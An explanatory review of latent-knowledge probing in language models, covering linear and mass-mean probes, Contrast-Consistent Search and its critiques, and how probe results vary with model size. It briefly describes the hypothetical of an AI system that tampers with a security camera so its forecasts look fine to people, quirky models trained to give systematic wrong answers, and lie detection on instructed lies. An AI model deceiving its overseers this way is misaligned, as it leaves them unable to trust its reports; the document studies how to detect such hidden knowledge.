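# How capable must a language model be for latent-knowledge probing to work?

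## What must a model be able to do before its knowledge can be probed?

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a large body of text, to predict which word or word fragment (token) comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. Latent-knowledge probing is a family of techniques for reading those numbers. A researcher collects the model's activations over true and false statements and, without changing the model, trains a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on statements outside its training set, the activations probably hold information about truth, and the probe can recover that information even where the model's written answer is wrong. "Latent knowledge" means information inside the model about whether something is true, whether or not the output shows it. The term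 doesn't imply that the model is aware of this information.

Successful probing depends on the model as much as on the probe. If a model didn't learn where Chicago is during training, no probe can find the answer in its activations, and a researcher who gets a null result may wrongly blame the method.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Much of this work goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) about an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor inside the system forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks the plan whose forecast looks best to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera while a thief takes the diamond, and their forecasts would look fine. Yet to forecast the faked picture correctly, the predictor must somewhere represent the tampering. The problem is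 to get that information out. One could train an extra output, the "reporter", on easy cases where people are sure of the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. They differ only on the hard cases, which are the ones that matter. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Asking a language model directly has a related weakness. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, points out that people often write false things, so the likeliest continuation of a text is not always the true one. Christiano and his co-authors want a solution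 that holds in the worst case. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, pursued the same aim empirically, on existing models, and most probing studies have followed them.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model given the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." splits it into tokens, including the full stop, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens. A probe reads the vector at a given layer and token, which is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model tested in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

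Of the many places to look, the full stop is a sensible one, because only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two city statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, then the Chicago sentence with its label left blank. They ran the same prompt again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved the activations. They then pasted the saved activations, one at a time, into the Chicago run and checked whether the model's answer moved towards TRUE. It did when they pasted over the city name, the end of the statement and its full stop, or the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They took the effect at the end of the statement as a sign that the model stores a result for the whole statement there. For this model they read the activation at layer 15.

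The researcher now does the same for many statements with known labels. Poulis and his co-authors used 1,594 city statements, 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. A linear probe assigns one weight to each number in the activation, adds up the weighted numbers and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training set, and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts w until true statements get high values and false ones get low values. w is a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call the truth direction. To score the Chicago sentence, which should not be in the training set, researchers read its activation at the full stop, subtract μ and take the weighted sum. If the sum were −2, the probe would return about 0.12, meaning "probably false".

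Researchers usually summarize such scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a probe that finds nothing gives about 0.5, the same as guessing. A value near 0 means that the probe separates true statements from false ones but ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

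Such inversions do occur, which is why researchers test transfer, a probe's performance on kinds of statement outside its training set. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain city statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the same probe scored an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. A plausible explanation is that the early-layer probe had picked up something like the association between a city and its country, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark measured a similar reversal in the probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to text, which correlated with truth at 0.85 for plain city statements and at −0.63 for negated ones.

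A probe might also rely on wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for this with classifiers that use only a statement's words, not the model's activations. They score close to 0.5 on most of the truth datasets. When trained on city statements and their negations and tested on negated Spanish-translation statements, the word-only classifier scored 0.50, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.96 on LLaMA-2 13B and 0.99 on LLaMA-2 70B. So those probes use information beyond the wording.

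### The common probes

The default method is logistic regression, which chooses w in the formula above to minimise prediction error on labelled examples. *LUMOS* (2026) follows the still-standard recipe of taking the last token's hidden state, fitting one logistic regression per layer, and keeping the layer with the best AUROC on a development set. A known weakness of logistic regression is that w may not point along the truth direction, even when it classifies well. If another feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference.

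Marks and Tegmark therefore proposed the mass-mean probe, which involves no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺), average those of the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p = σ(θ · x)

where x is the activation after centring. For new statements of the same kind as the training data they use σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x) instead. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages, and its inverse corrects the decision boundary for interference while θ keeps its direction. To see which direction the model actually uses, Marks and Tegmark added each one to the activations of false Spanish–English translation statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions from the plain city data, the mass-mean direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gives for true statements; logistic regression managed 13%. In the 70B model the two were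 nearly level. The method is cheap enough that it remains in use: *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes such a difference from fifty labelled examples and reports an AUROC of 0.693 for telling correct from incorrect answers. That beats the output baseline, meaning what one can learn from the model's own answer probabilities, though it is a long way from reliable.

Both methods need labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and his co-authors introduced, does without them. It starts from contrast pairs, two texts that differ only in the answer given: "Is Chicago in Canada? Yes" and "Is Chicago in Canada? No". One of the two must be true. CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. It then looks for a linear probe whose outputs p⁺ and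 p⁻ for the two texts make the sum of two losses small:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss penalises a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. A useless probe that returns 0.5 for everything has zero consistency loss, so CCS adds a confidence loss that penalises it. The confidence loss alone would be zero for a probe that returns 0 for everything, but the sum of the two losses penalises both probes. A pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25, and 0 and 0 gives 1. For the final answer, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for "Yes" in the first pair.

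The CCS losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so in their evaluation Burns and colleagues took whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also trained logistic regression with correct labels on the same activations and treated its accuracy as a supervised ceiling. This ceiling is a useful reference because CCS did far better on some models than on others.

### What the model has to supply

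Burns and his co-authors write in the limitations section of their paper that CCS assumes there is a direction along which true and false inputs are well separated, so that a probe trained with labels would succeed. For this direction to exist, they write, the model must be able to evaluate the truth of the input and must actively do so. They say it is not clear exactly when these conditions hold. A linear probe also requires the result to be present in the activations in a form that a weighted sum can detect. A model can lack any one of these while having the others.

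The model must be capable of working out the answer that the probe looks for. If a village is so small that no text in the training data mentions it, the model has no answer to store about whether the village is in Slovenia, in linear form or any other, however explicitly it is asked. Marks and Tegmark deliberately avoided this problem by using only statements that their models were very likely to understand. With harder facts, probing can get worse gradually. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a single direction falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts that the model cannot produce grows.

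The evidence from arithmetic is less clear. Poulis and his co-authors asked Llama-3.1-8B outright whether equations were correct. At layer 25, true and false equations with one operation separated well, but for three operations, as in (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even a probe trained on such equations reached an AUROC of only 0.59. This is probably because the model could not reliably do the arithmetic, but they did not compare the probes with the model's own answers and could not rule out a non-linear encoding. Poor transfer does not prove that a model lacks an ability either. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five, but a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model did encode the information.

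Probing may also require active evaluation, meaning that the model judges whether each sentence is true, and it is not obvious why training to predict text would teach it to do this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that it helps because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore assign a higher probability to another, and so predict the text better. They trained small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) on artificial sequences that pair a subject with an attribute, then a second subject with a second attribute. In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random.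 The gain from tracking truth equals the binary entropy of the percentage of true sequences. This is one bit per sequence at 50% but about 0.08 bits at 99%, so the incentive to track truth is weak when most of the text is true.

The networks learned the facts within about 1,000 batches of training and completed more than 99% of the true sequences correctly, but a linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after some 7,500 batches. Between those points, the networks knew the facts without evaluating whether a sequence was true. Their behaviour is evidence against the possibility that they were evaluating sequences in a form that linear probes miss. Early in training, they still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty after a false first pair, and that confidence fell at roughly the time the probe began to work. When the training data contained no false sequences,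 this network never developed the separation, although a simpler version with fixed attention did.

A researcher can also prompt the model to judge whether a statement is true. Poulis et al. compared activations from bare statements with those from the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to bare statements about cities, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the question was included. Probing results therefore depend partly on the prompt, not only on the model.

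The small networks also show that information can be present without being linearly readable. In the theoretical version that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, true sequences have shorter activation vectors than false ones just before the normalisation step, which rescales vectors to a common length. The two classes are like a cluster of points inside a ring, which can be told apart by distance from the centre but not by a straight line. Accordingly, in the trained network, a linear probe did no better before normalisation than always guessing the more common class, but it succeeded right after. Probing the wrong layer can mislead in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts but considerably later for arithmetic.

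### Capability, size, compute and age

Capability here means what a model can do with particular statements. It is measured on those statements, and it differs from one set to another within the same model, as the city and arithmetic results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest. It is distinct from parameter count, training compute and release date. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the network. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, which grows with both the parameter count and the quantity of text. The release date is a rough hint at how good the data and training methods were. In the small networks, the parameter count is the same at batch 1,000 and batch 7,500, but a truth probe fails at batch 1,000 and works at batch 7,500.

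Researchers still use parameter count as a proxy for capability, partly because developers often publish it, while capability has to be measured again for every set of statements. The proxy is also fairly sound within one model family. The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 have much in common apart from their size, so Marks and Tegmark could reasonably write that linear truth representations appear "at sufficient scale". They expected larger models to label statements better, but note that it is not obvious that probes on larger models should also transfer better to other kinds of statement, so they set out to test this.

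Parameter count is a much weaker guide to capability across model families, since data, training method and size all change at once. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Cooney reports that all four got better at detecting lies the models were instructed to tell as model capability increased. This finding is more useful than a parameter count to someone choosing a model.

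## Why did the first unsupervised probes work on some models and not on others?

In 2022, the study that started most of this work, by Burns and colleagues, tested a label-free method called CCS on six language models. CCS recovered most of what a probe with labels could find in some models, but less than half in others. Parameter count was a poor guide to how well it worked. Other researchers have since tried to explain the gap and close it, with partial success.

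### Six models, ten datasets

The six models have three designs. GPT-J is autoregressive, like most chatbots. It reads from left to right, so each token's activation can use only the text before it. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which learned by filling in masked words and can use the text on both sides of a token. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 join an encoder, which reads the input, to a decoder, which writes the output. UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 with further training, UnifiedQA on question answering and T0 on many kinds of task written as prompts.

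The ten datasets cover sentiment in film and product reviews, topics of news and encyclopedia texts, whether one passage implies or answers another, which ending of a story is more likely, cause and effect, yes/no questions about a passage, and physical common sense. Burns and colleagues turned each into a choice between two answers. For example, the review "I loved this movie." becomes a contrast pair, with one text ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". Most of these tasks test comprehension more than recall of stored facts, because the answer depends on text the model has just read.

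They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the small cause-and-effect set, with the two answers equally common, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They phrased each task in 8 to 13 ways. They read the last token's activation in the last layer, trained CCS ten times from random starting points, and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could identify without labels.

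Their output baseline, "calibrated zero-shot", compares the model's probabilities for the two answers, then shifts the threshold until each answer is chosen half the time. This corrects for a general bias towards one answer, and it raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average. RoBERTa and DeBERTa don't answer questions without further training, so the researchers first trained both on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

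| Model | Parameters (billions) | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) | Share recovered by CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | at most 0.4 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 41% |
| DeBERTa | at most 1.5 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 79% |
| GPT-J | 6 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 42% |
| T5 | 11 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 62% |
| UnifiedQA | 11 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 81% |

Average accuracy across these five models was 67.2% for zero-shot, 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for the supervised ceiling. The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. This inflated its zero-shot accuracy, which was 90.5%. Oddly, CCS reached only 77.6% on T0, although the supervised ceiling was also 90.5%.

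The last column follows from the other figures. Guessing gives 50%, so the share of the above-chance signal that CCS recovered is

(CCS − 50) / (ceiling − 50)

CCS recovered 11.7 of the 28.1 points above chance that the supervised probe reached on GPT-J, or about 42%. On UnifiedQA it recovered 32.1 of 39.8 points, or about 81%. Both probes read the same activations, so GPT-J held usable information that CCS missed. If CCS had recovered 81% on GPT-J too, it would have scored about 72.7%. So roughly 9 points of the 20-point gap between the models come from GPT-J holding less usable information, and 11 come from CCS recovering a smaller share of it.

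This reading is uncertain because a probe trained with labels can learn the task from them. On film reviews, it only needs to combine the tone of the review with the word at the end, and it would score well even if the model never judged whether the answer was right. The 78.1% shows that GPT-J's activations contain the information needed to decide the answer, but not whether GPT-J had decided it. CCS depends much more than logistic regression on the model having made that decision.

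### Size, design and training

The paper gives a size only for GPT-J, in its list of references, but the other sizes are easy to work out. T5 and UnifiedQA are the 11-billion-parameter versions. The largest DeBERTa that its developers released has about 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest RoBERTa about 0.36 billion. DeBERTa has at most a quarter of GPT-J's parameters, yet it scored 17 points higher under CCS and 8 points higher under the supervised probe. T5 and UnifiedQA are equally large, but their scores are more than 10 points apart. Other differences between the models outweighed size here, though five models are too few to rule out that size helps when everything else is equal.

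Architecture is a better candidate, though it doesn't account for RoBERTa. GPT-J is the only autoregressive model of the six. An encoder has an advantage in summing up a whole text in one vector because it processes all of the text before producing its output, and in T5 and UnifiedQA the decoder uses that output to answer. But RoBERTa is also an encoder, and CCS recovered no more of the signal from it than from GPT-J.

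The effect of question-answering training is easier to isolate, since UnifiedQA is T5 with that training added. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 58.8% to 80.4% and CCS accuracy from 71.5% to 82.1%. The supervised ceiling rose by only 5 points, so most of the information was already in T5. The extra training seems to have made it easier to find without labels, perhaps because a model trained to answer questions represents "this answer is right" more strongly. UnifiedQA's training data included one of the ten test datasets, the yes/no questions, but Burns and colleagues didn't expect this overlap to matter much.

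Task training is not strictly necessary, though. On product reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy with a DeBERTa that had only been trained to fill in masked words, against 71.6% for an adapted zero-shot method. The prompts placed the answer in the middle so that the model's final output would contain little information about it. Task training is not sufficient either, since CCS reached only 77.6% on T0, which had it. Training CCS on all ten datasets at once raised its accuracy on T0 to 84.8%, so part of T0's shortfall came from the probe's training data. The same change raised accuracy on GPT-J only from 61.7% to 62.1%.

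The researchers also tried a much cruder method than CCS. It takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. This method uses no consistency loss and no labels, yet it averaged 70.1%, about a point below CCS. It also did poorly on the same models, with 65.7% on RoBERTa and 60.8% on GPT-J. Since two such different methods did poorly on the same activations, it is more likely that truth is not among the most prominent differences there than that the details of CCS are at fault.

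The evidence for the paper's best-known claim, that CCS can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong, also depends on the choice of model. To mislead the models, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers before each prompt. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. No other model's output accuracy fell by more than about three points, and GPT-J's rose. A prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the absurd prefix may have confused UnifiedQA more than misled it. The demonstration needed a model that was accurate enough for a drop to matter and also easily confused, and UnifiedQA was the only one of the six that was both.

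### Roger's second look

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. For each model, he kept only the datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. This filter is useful because it removes most cases where the model lacks the information, so the results mainly test whether CCS can find it.

Roger first checked how well probes score without training. Random directions averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets, partly because the scoring rule flips the answers of any probe that scores below 50%, so a probe with 25% accuracy is scored at 75%. This rule also makes 50% too low a floor, so the weak results look better than they are. With a floor of 55%, CCS's share of the signal would drop from 42% to 29% in GPT-J, but only from 81% to 78% in UnifiedQA. In the comments on Roger's post, Burns doubted that random probes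 do so well on most models and datasets, and pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

Roger then asked whether CCS had found a unique truth direction. He trained probes over 20 rounds, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy hardly fell. For a probe trained on all of UnifiedQA's datasets together, it dropped from 92% to 91% when the first direction was excluded. Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the model's "beliefs" and that picking the right one could be hard.

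That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. If every true statement sat at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate alone would be a perfect classifier. The coordinates would be at right angles to each other, yet they would all sort the statements in the same way. Burns made this objection, arguing that the relevant test is whether the 20 probes disagree about any statements, which Roger had not shown. Another of Roger's results fits this reading. When he removed the single direction from the average false activation to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and the supervised probe fell to about 50%. A single direction therefore held all the information that these linear probes could use, and CCS had found only something correlated with it.

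The probes were also less consistent than the theory behind them requires. A probe that returns 0.4 for every text has a CCS loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2, the lowest loss any constant answer can achieve. Trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on new examples. They often rated "yes" and "no" to the same question as both true or both false. In those cases they were right only because the error on one answer tended to be smaller than the margin by which they got the other right. Burns replied that he saw CCS as a way to sort examples into two groups and cared mainly about how accurately it sorted them. He acknowledged that the histogram of confident probabilities in the original paper came from training data.

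CCS on GPT-J's last layer became much worse when Roger added a few words after the answer, such as "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:", but logistic regression was unaffected. On UnifiedQA, the added words made no difference. CCS was much more robust on GPT-J when it used the layer eight before the end (the model has 28). Roger tentatively suggests that the last layers of an autoregressive model retain mainly what helps to predict the next token. Whether an answer was correct may help to predict the token right after it, but the token after "Mark for this question:" also depends on other things.

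A researcher can use this to decide where to probe an autoregressive model, but it doesn't explain GPT-J's 61.7% accuracy. The original prompts ended with the answer, and Roger found about the same accuracy at both depths for such prompts. At the time, he advised researchers who wanted clean results to use CCS on UnifiedQA and avoid GPT models.

### Attempts at repair

Other groups tried to fix CCS's weakness on autoregressive models. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) looked for the causes of the poor performance and report that they improved it by reproducing earlier changes by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen. Since the models stayed the same, at least some of the original shortfall must have come from the procedure.

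Bashkansky and colleagues also added a baseline that the original paper lacked, based on work by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023). It turns an intermediate layer's activation into a prediction, as if the network had stopped there. Halawi and colleagues gave models a few worked examples before each question, either correct or incorrect. In the early layers, both kinds of examples led to similar predictions. The incorrect examples lowered accuracy only after a certain "critical layer". So a correct answer may be available halfway through the network without any probe, and a probe that beats only the final output may not have found anything that this baseline would miss.

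EleutherAI made the most systematic attempt. Its researchers had found that CCS could vary a lot between runs, datasets and models, so that one might need many trials to get a good probe. They began from the crude method, the top principal component, and showed why it works nearly as well as CCS. For any two quantities A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If A is the score of the "yes" text and B the score of the "no" text, then a direction with a large variance of A − B tends to be one where the two scores move in opposite directions. That is close to what CCS's consistency loss demands. Their method, VINC-S, makes the ingredients explicit and looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximises

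wᵀ (α A_conf + β A_inv + γ A_cons + σ A_sup) w

Each A is a matrix computed from the activations. A_conf rewards directions along which statements differ strongly, A_inv rewards equal scores for paraphrases, A_cons rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and A_sup uses any available labels. The four Greek letters are weights that the researcher sets. The solution is an eigenvector of the combined matrix. It can be computed directly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point.

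EleutherAI tested the probe on 12 "quirky" models, each trained to answer truthfully when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. The probe was trained on easy questions in Alice's contexts, then had to rank answers to harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference between the average true and false activations and 0.611 for the principal-component method. The best settings gave no weight to negation consistency, which CCS relies on, and including it lowered the average AUROC. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". However, the probes read activations at a token position where the models had not been trained to be quirky, so the test may understate how well all the methods work.

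*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) makes some of this work available as software. It offers a version of CCS with a faster optimiser and extra parameters that determine which end of the direction means "true", and it also trains supervised probes for comparison. The changes to CCS make it more convenient to use, but they don't make truth more prominent in a model that represents it weakly.

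Burns had described CCS as "more of a prototype than something ready for practice", and it was still unreliable in 2025. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports several datasets on which CCS beats chance on average but gives results that vary with the random start. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS scored 67% on school mathematics, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 53% on judging which of two replies is better, even with the best layer and the better sign chosen afterwards. The paper's own label-free algorithm scored 77%, 91% and 68% on the same tasks. As with GPT-J, CCS extracted far less from the model than was possible.

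### Whatever is most prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, went further and argued that CCS was never looking for knowledge in the first place. Their main theorem is short. Take any property that divides the questions in two, for instance whether a question ends with the word "Shed" or the word "Banana", and let h be 1 for the one and 0 for the other. Now imagine a probe that returns p⁺ = h for the "yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "no" text. Its losses are

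consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The probe is perfect by the standard of CCS, but its final answer is h, which has nothing to do with truth. A low loss therefore can't by itself be taken as a sign of knowledge, although the theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can do this on a given model's activations, or that training will find such a probe. The property the probe learns must then depend on what stands out in the activations, and so on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

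They tested this on three models: T5 with 11 billion parameters, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the autoregressive Chinchilla with 70 billion. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods classified the sentiment of the unaltered reviews well, but their accuracy dropped to 50% when the extra word was added. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random start, detected the added word with 100% accuracy. A plot of the activations still showed sentiment as a weaker grouping, so the model had kept the information and a supervised probe could still use it.

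Film reviews aren't normally followed by the word "Banana", so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave the review, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt included a few worked examples in which Alice identified the topic of each text correctly unless it was a company. She always answered wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while the principal-component method mostly gave the right one.

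Subtracting the average "yes" and "no" activations beforehand does not ensure that the probe finds truth. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, this removes only the most prominent difference within the pairs, the answer word. The next most prominent difference may be truth or something else. On easy sentiment data it is often close to truth, which is probably why CCS seemed to work so well there. If training on questions and answers makes correctness more prominent, that would also explain the difference between T5 and UnifiedQA.

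Farquhar and colleagues do not think a stronger model escapes the problem, and they expect greater capability to bring new distractions. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe. These sets of beliefs are each about as consistent as knowledge is, so adding more consistency rules to the probe would not filter them out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect a model to have a great many truth-like features, whereas Burns had hoped there would be few enough to list and check one by one.

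Their experiments support only part of this. Chinchilla has more than six times as many parameters as T5, and its probes were just as easy to distract, so scale alone does not solve the problem, at least up to 70 billion parameters and in models from 2022 or earlier. But they concede that the probes in the Alice experiment may not have tracked a simulated person's beliefs. A feature that registers whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt would give the same results, and a fairly weak model could compute that. The company experiment is harder to explain by word matching, but its effect was weaker and depended on the method.

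The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between T5 and its instruction-tuned version, which have the same size and design. The tuned model showed a similar pattern, but the result was equally clear only when the researchers added several sentences in which Alice repeated that the review was positive. Tuning seems to have made the model harder to distract, though it could still be distracted.

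## What changes in a truth probe as the model gets larger?

The models in the first CCS study differed in size, architecture and training, so it is hard to isolate the effect of size from the results. A better comparison uses several sizes from one model family, and the best-known example is in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*. The first version, from 2023, covered two models, both with 13 billion parameters, and listed this as a limitation. The 2024 revision used the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. These models are now old, but the experiment is still the natural place to start.

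### Easy statements, on purpose

Marks and Tegmark's main datasets consist of sentences whose truth is hard to dispute. One contains 1,496 sentences that each place a city in a country, half of them correctly. They used only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, and left out city-states and cities that share a name. They sampled the countries for the false sentences in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise a probe could have learned that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

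Another 354 sentences translate a Spanish word into English. Two sets of 1,980 sentences each compare numbers, using "larger than" in one set ("Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four") and "smaller than" in the other. They use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that aren't multiples of ten, which give 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Other sets contain negated city and translation sentences, or pairs of city sentences joined with "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so the whole sentence is true half the time.

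The easy facts make it fairer to compare models of different sizes. If a 70B model has learned where a town is and a 7B model hasn't, a probe will do better on the larger model for that reason alone. If both have learned the facts, any remaining difference more likely comes from how they represent truth. This safeguard is weaker for the smallest model, because Marks and Tegmark originally picked statements that a 13B model was likely to understand. They also tested on three harder sets, whose claims are sometimes ambiguous or obscure. In one set, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labeled true.

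All the probes read the activation at the final full stop, which the patching experiment described earlier had pointed to in the 13B model. When Marks and Tegmark repeated that experiment on the other sizes, they found that the 7B model also stored information about the whole statement at the full stop. The 70B model did so for city statements but not for translations. There is therefore less evidence for probing the 70B model at the full stop, and a probe that does badly there may have read the wrong position.

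### Which number is larger?

The difference between the sizes is clearest where Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together along their top two principal components. This procedure uses no labels, so true and false statements form separate groups only if truth is among the most prominent features.

In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features of the wording, such as which tokens they contained. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, a single direction separated true from false statements of both kinds.

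The 13B pattern could arise if the model prominently represents whether the first number is bigger. The first number is bigger both in "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", which is true, and in "Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four", which is false. A probe that reads this feature would classify every "larger than" statement correctly and every "smaller than" statement incorrectly.

The plots show only what is most prominent, though, and this depends on the data. Marks and Tegmark left out small numbers because the original LLaMA-13B represents the gap between one and ten as much wider than the gap between fifty and sixty, so number size would have dominated the plots. Even with the restricted range, the top component for "larger than" statements in that model seems to track how far apart the two numbers are. A model can therefore represent truth even if such a plot doesn't show it. LLaMA-2-13B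 evidently does, because probes trained only on number comparisons in both it and the 70B model were more than 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where knowing which number is bigger would not have helped.

### Transfer, and a control for likely text

Overall, the probes transferred better between datasets in the larger models. The gain from 13B to 70B was sometimes tiny because the 13B probes were already close to perfect, as in transfer from city statements to negated translations. For such pairs of datasets, any large effect of model size must occur below 13B.

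Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset called "likely" to test whether the probes detect how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. If so, the change with size might only reflect larger models' better estimates of probability. The dataset contains 10,000 pieces of ordinary text written by LLaMA-13B, most of which make no factual claim. Each ends with either the token that the model considered most likely or the one it ranked 100th. A probe trained on these texts learns to tell likely from unlikely endings, and learns about truth only if likelihood and truth are correlated.

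The statements a language model rates as most likely are often not the true ones. After "China is not a country in", LLaMA-13B's top prediction is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. The model also assigns a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". Probes trained on control texts that varied in likelihood rather than truth failed to classify true and false statements accurately. Probes trained on true and false statements often transferred well even to negated sentences, where the false version tends to be more probable, so likelihood can't account for the transfer. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the control doesn't separate truth from what most people believe, because the two coincide in these datasets.

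### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can be accurate because of a feature that the model itself ignores. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false translation statements, tests for this. The model had to label each statement TRUE or FALSE, and they computed

PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)

from the probabilities of the two labels. They scaled the direction so that adding it would carry the average false statement to the average true one. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the gap that this closes:

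NIE = (PD_changed − PD_false) / (PD_true − PD_false)

Suppose PD averages −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones. If adding the direction raises it to 0.27 for the false statements, the NIE is 0.77 / 1 = 0.77. An NIE of 0 means adding the direction changed nothing, and 1 means the model treats false statements just like true ones. Researchers can also reverse the test by subtracting the direction from true statements.

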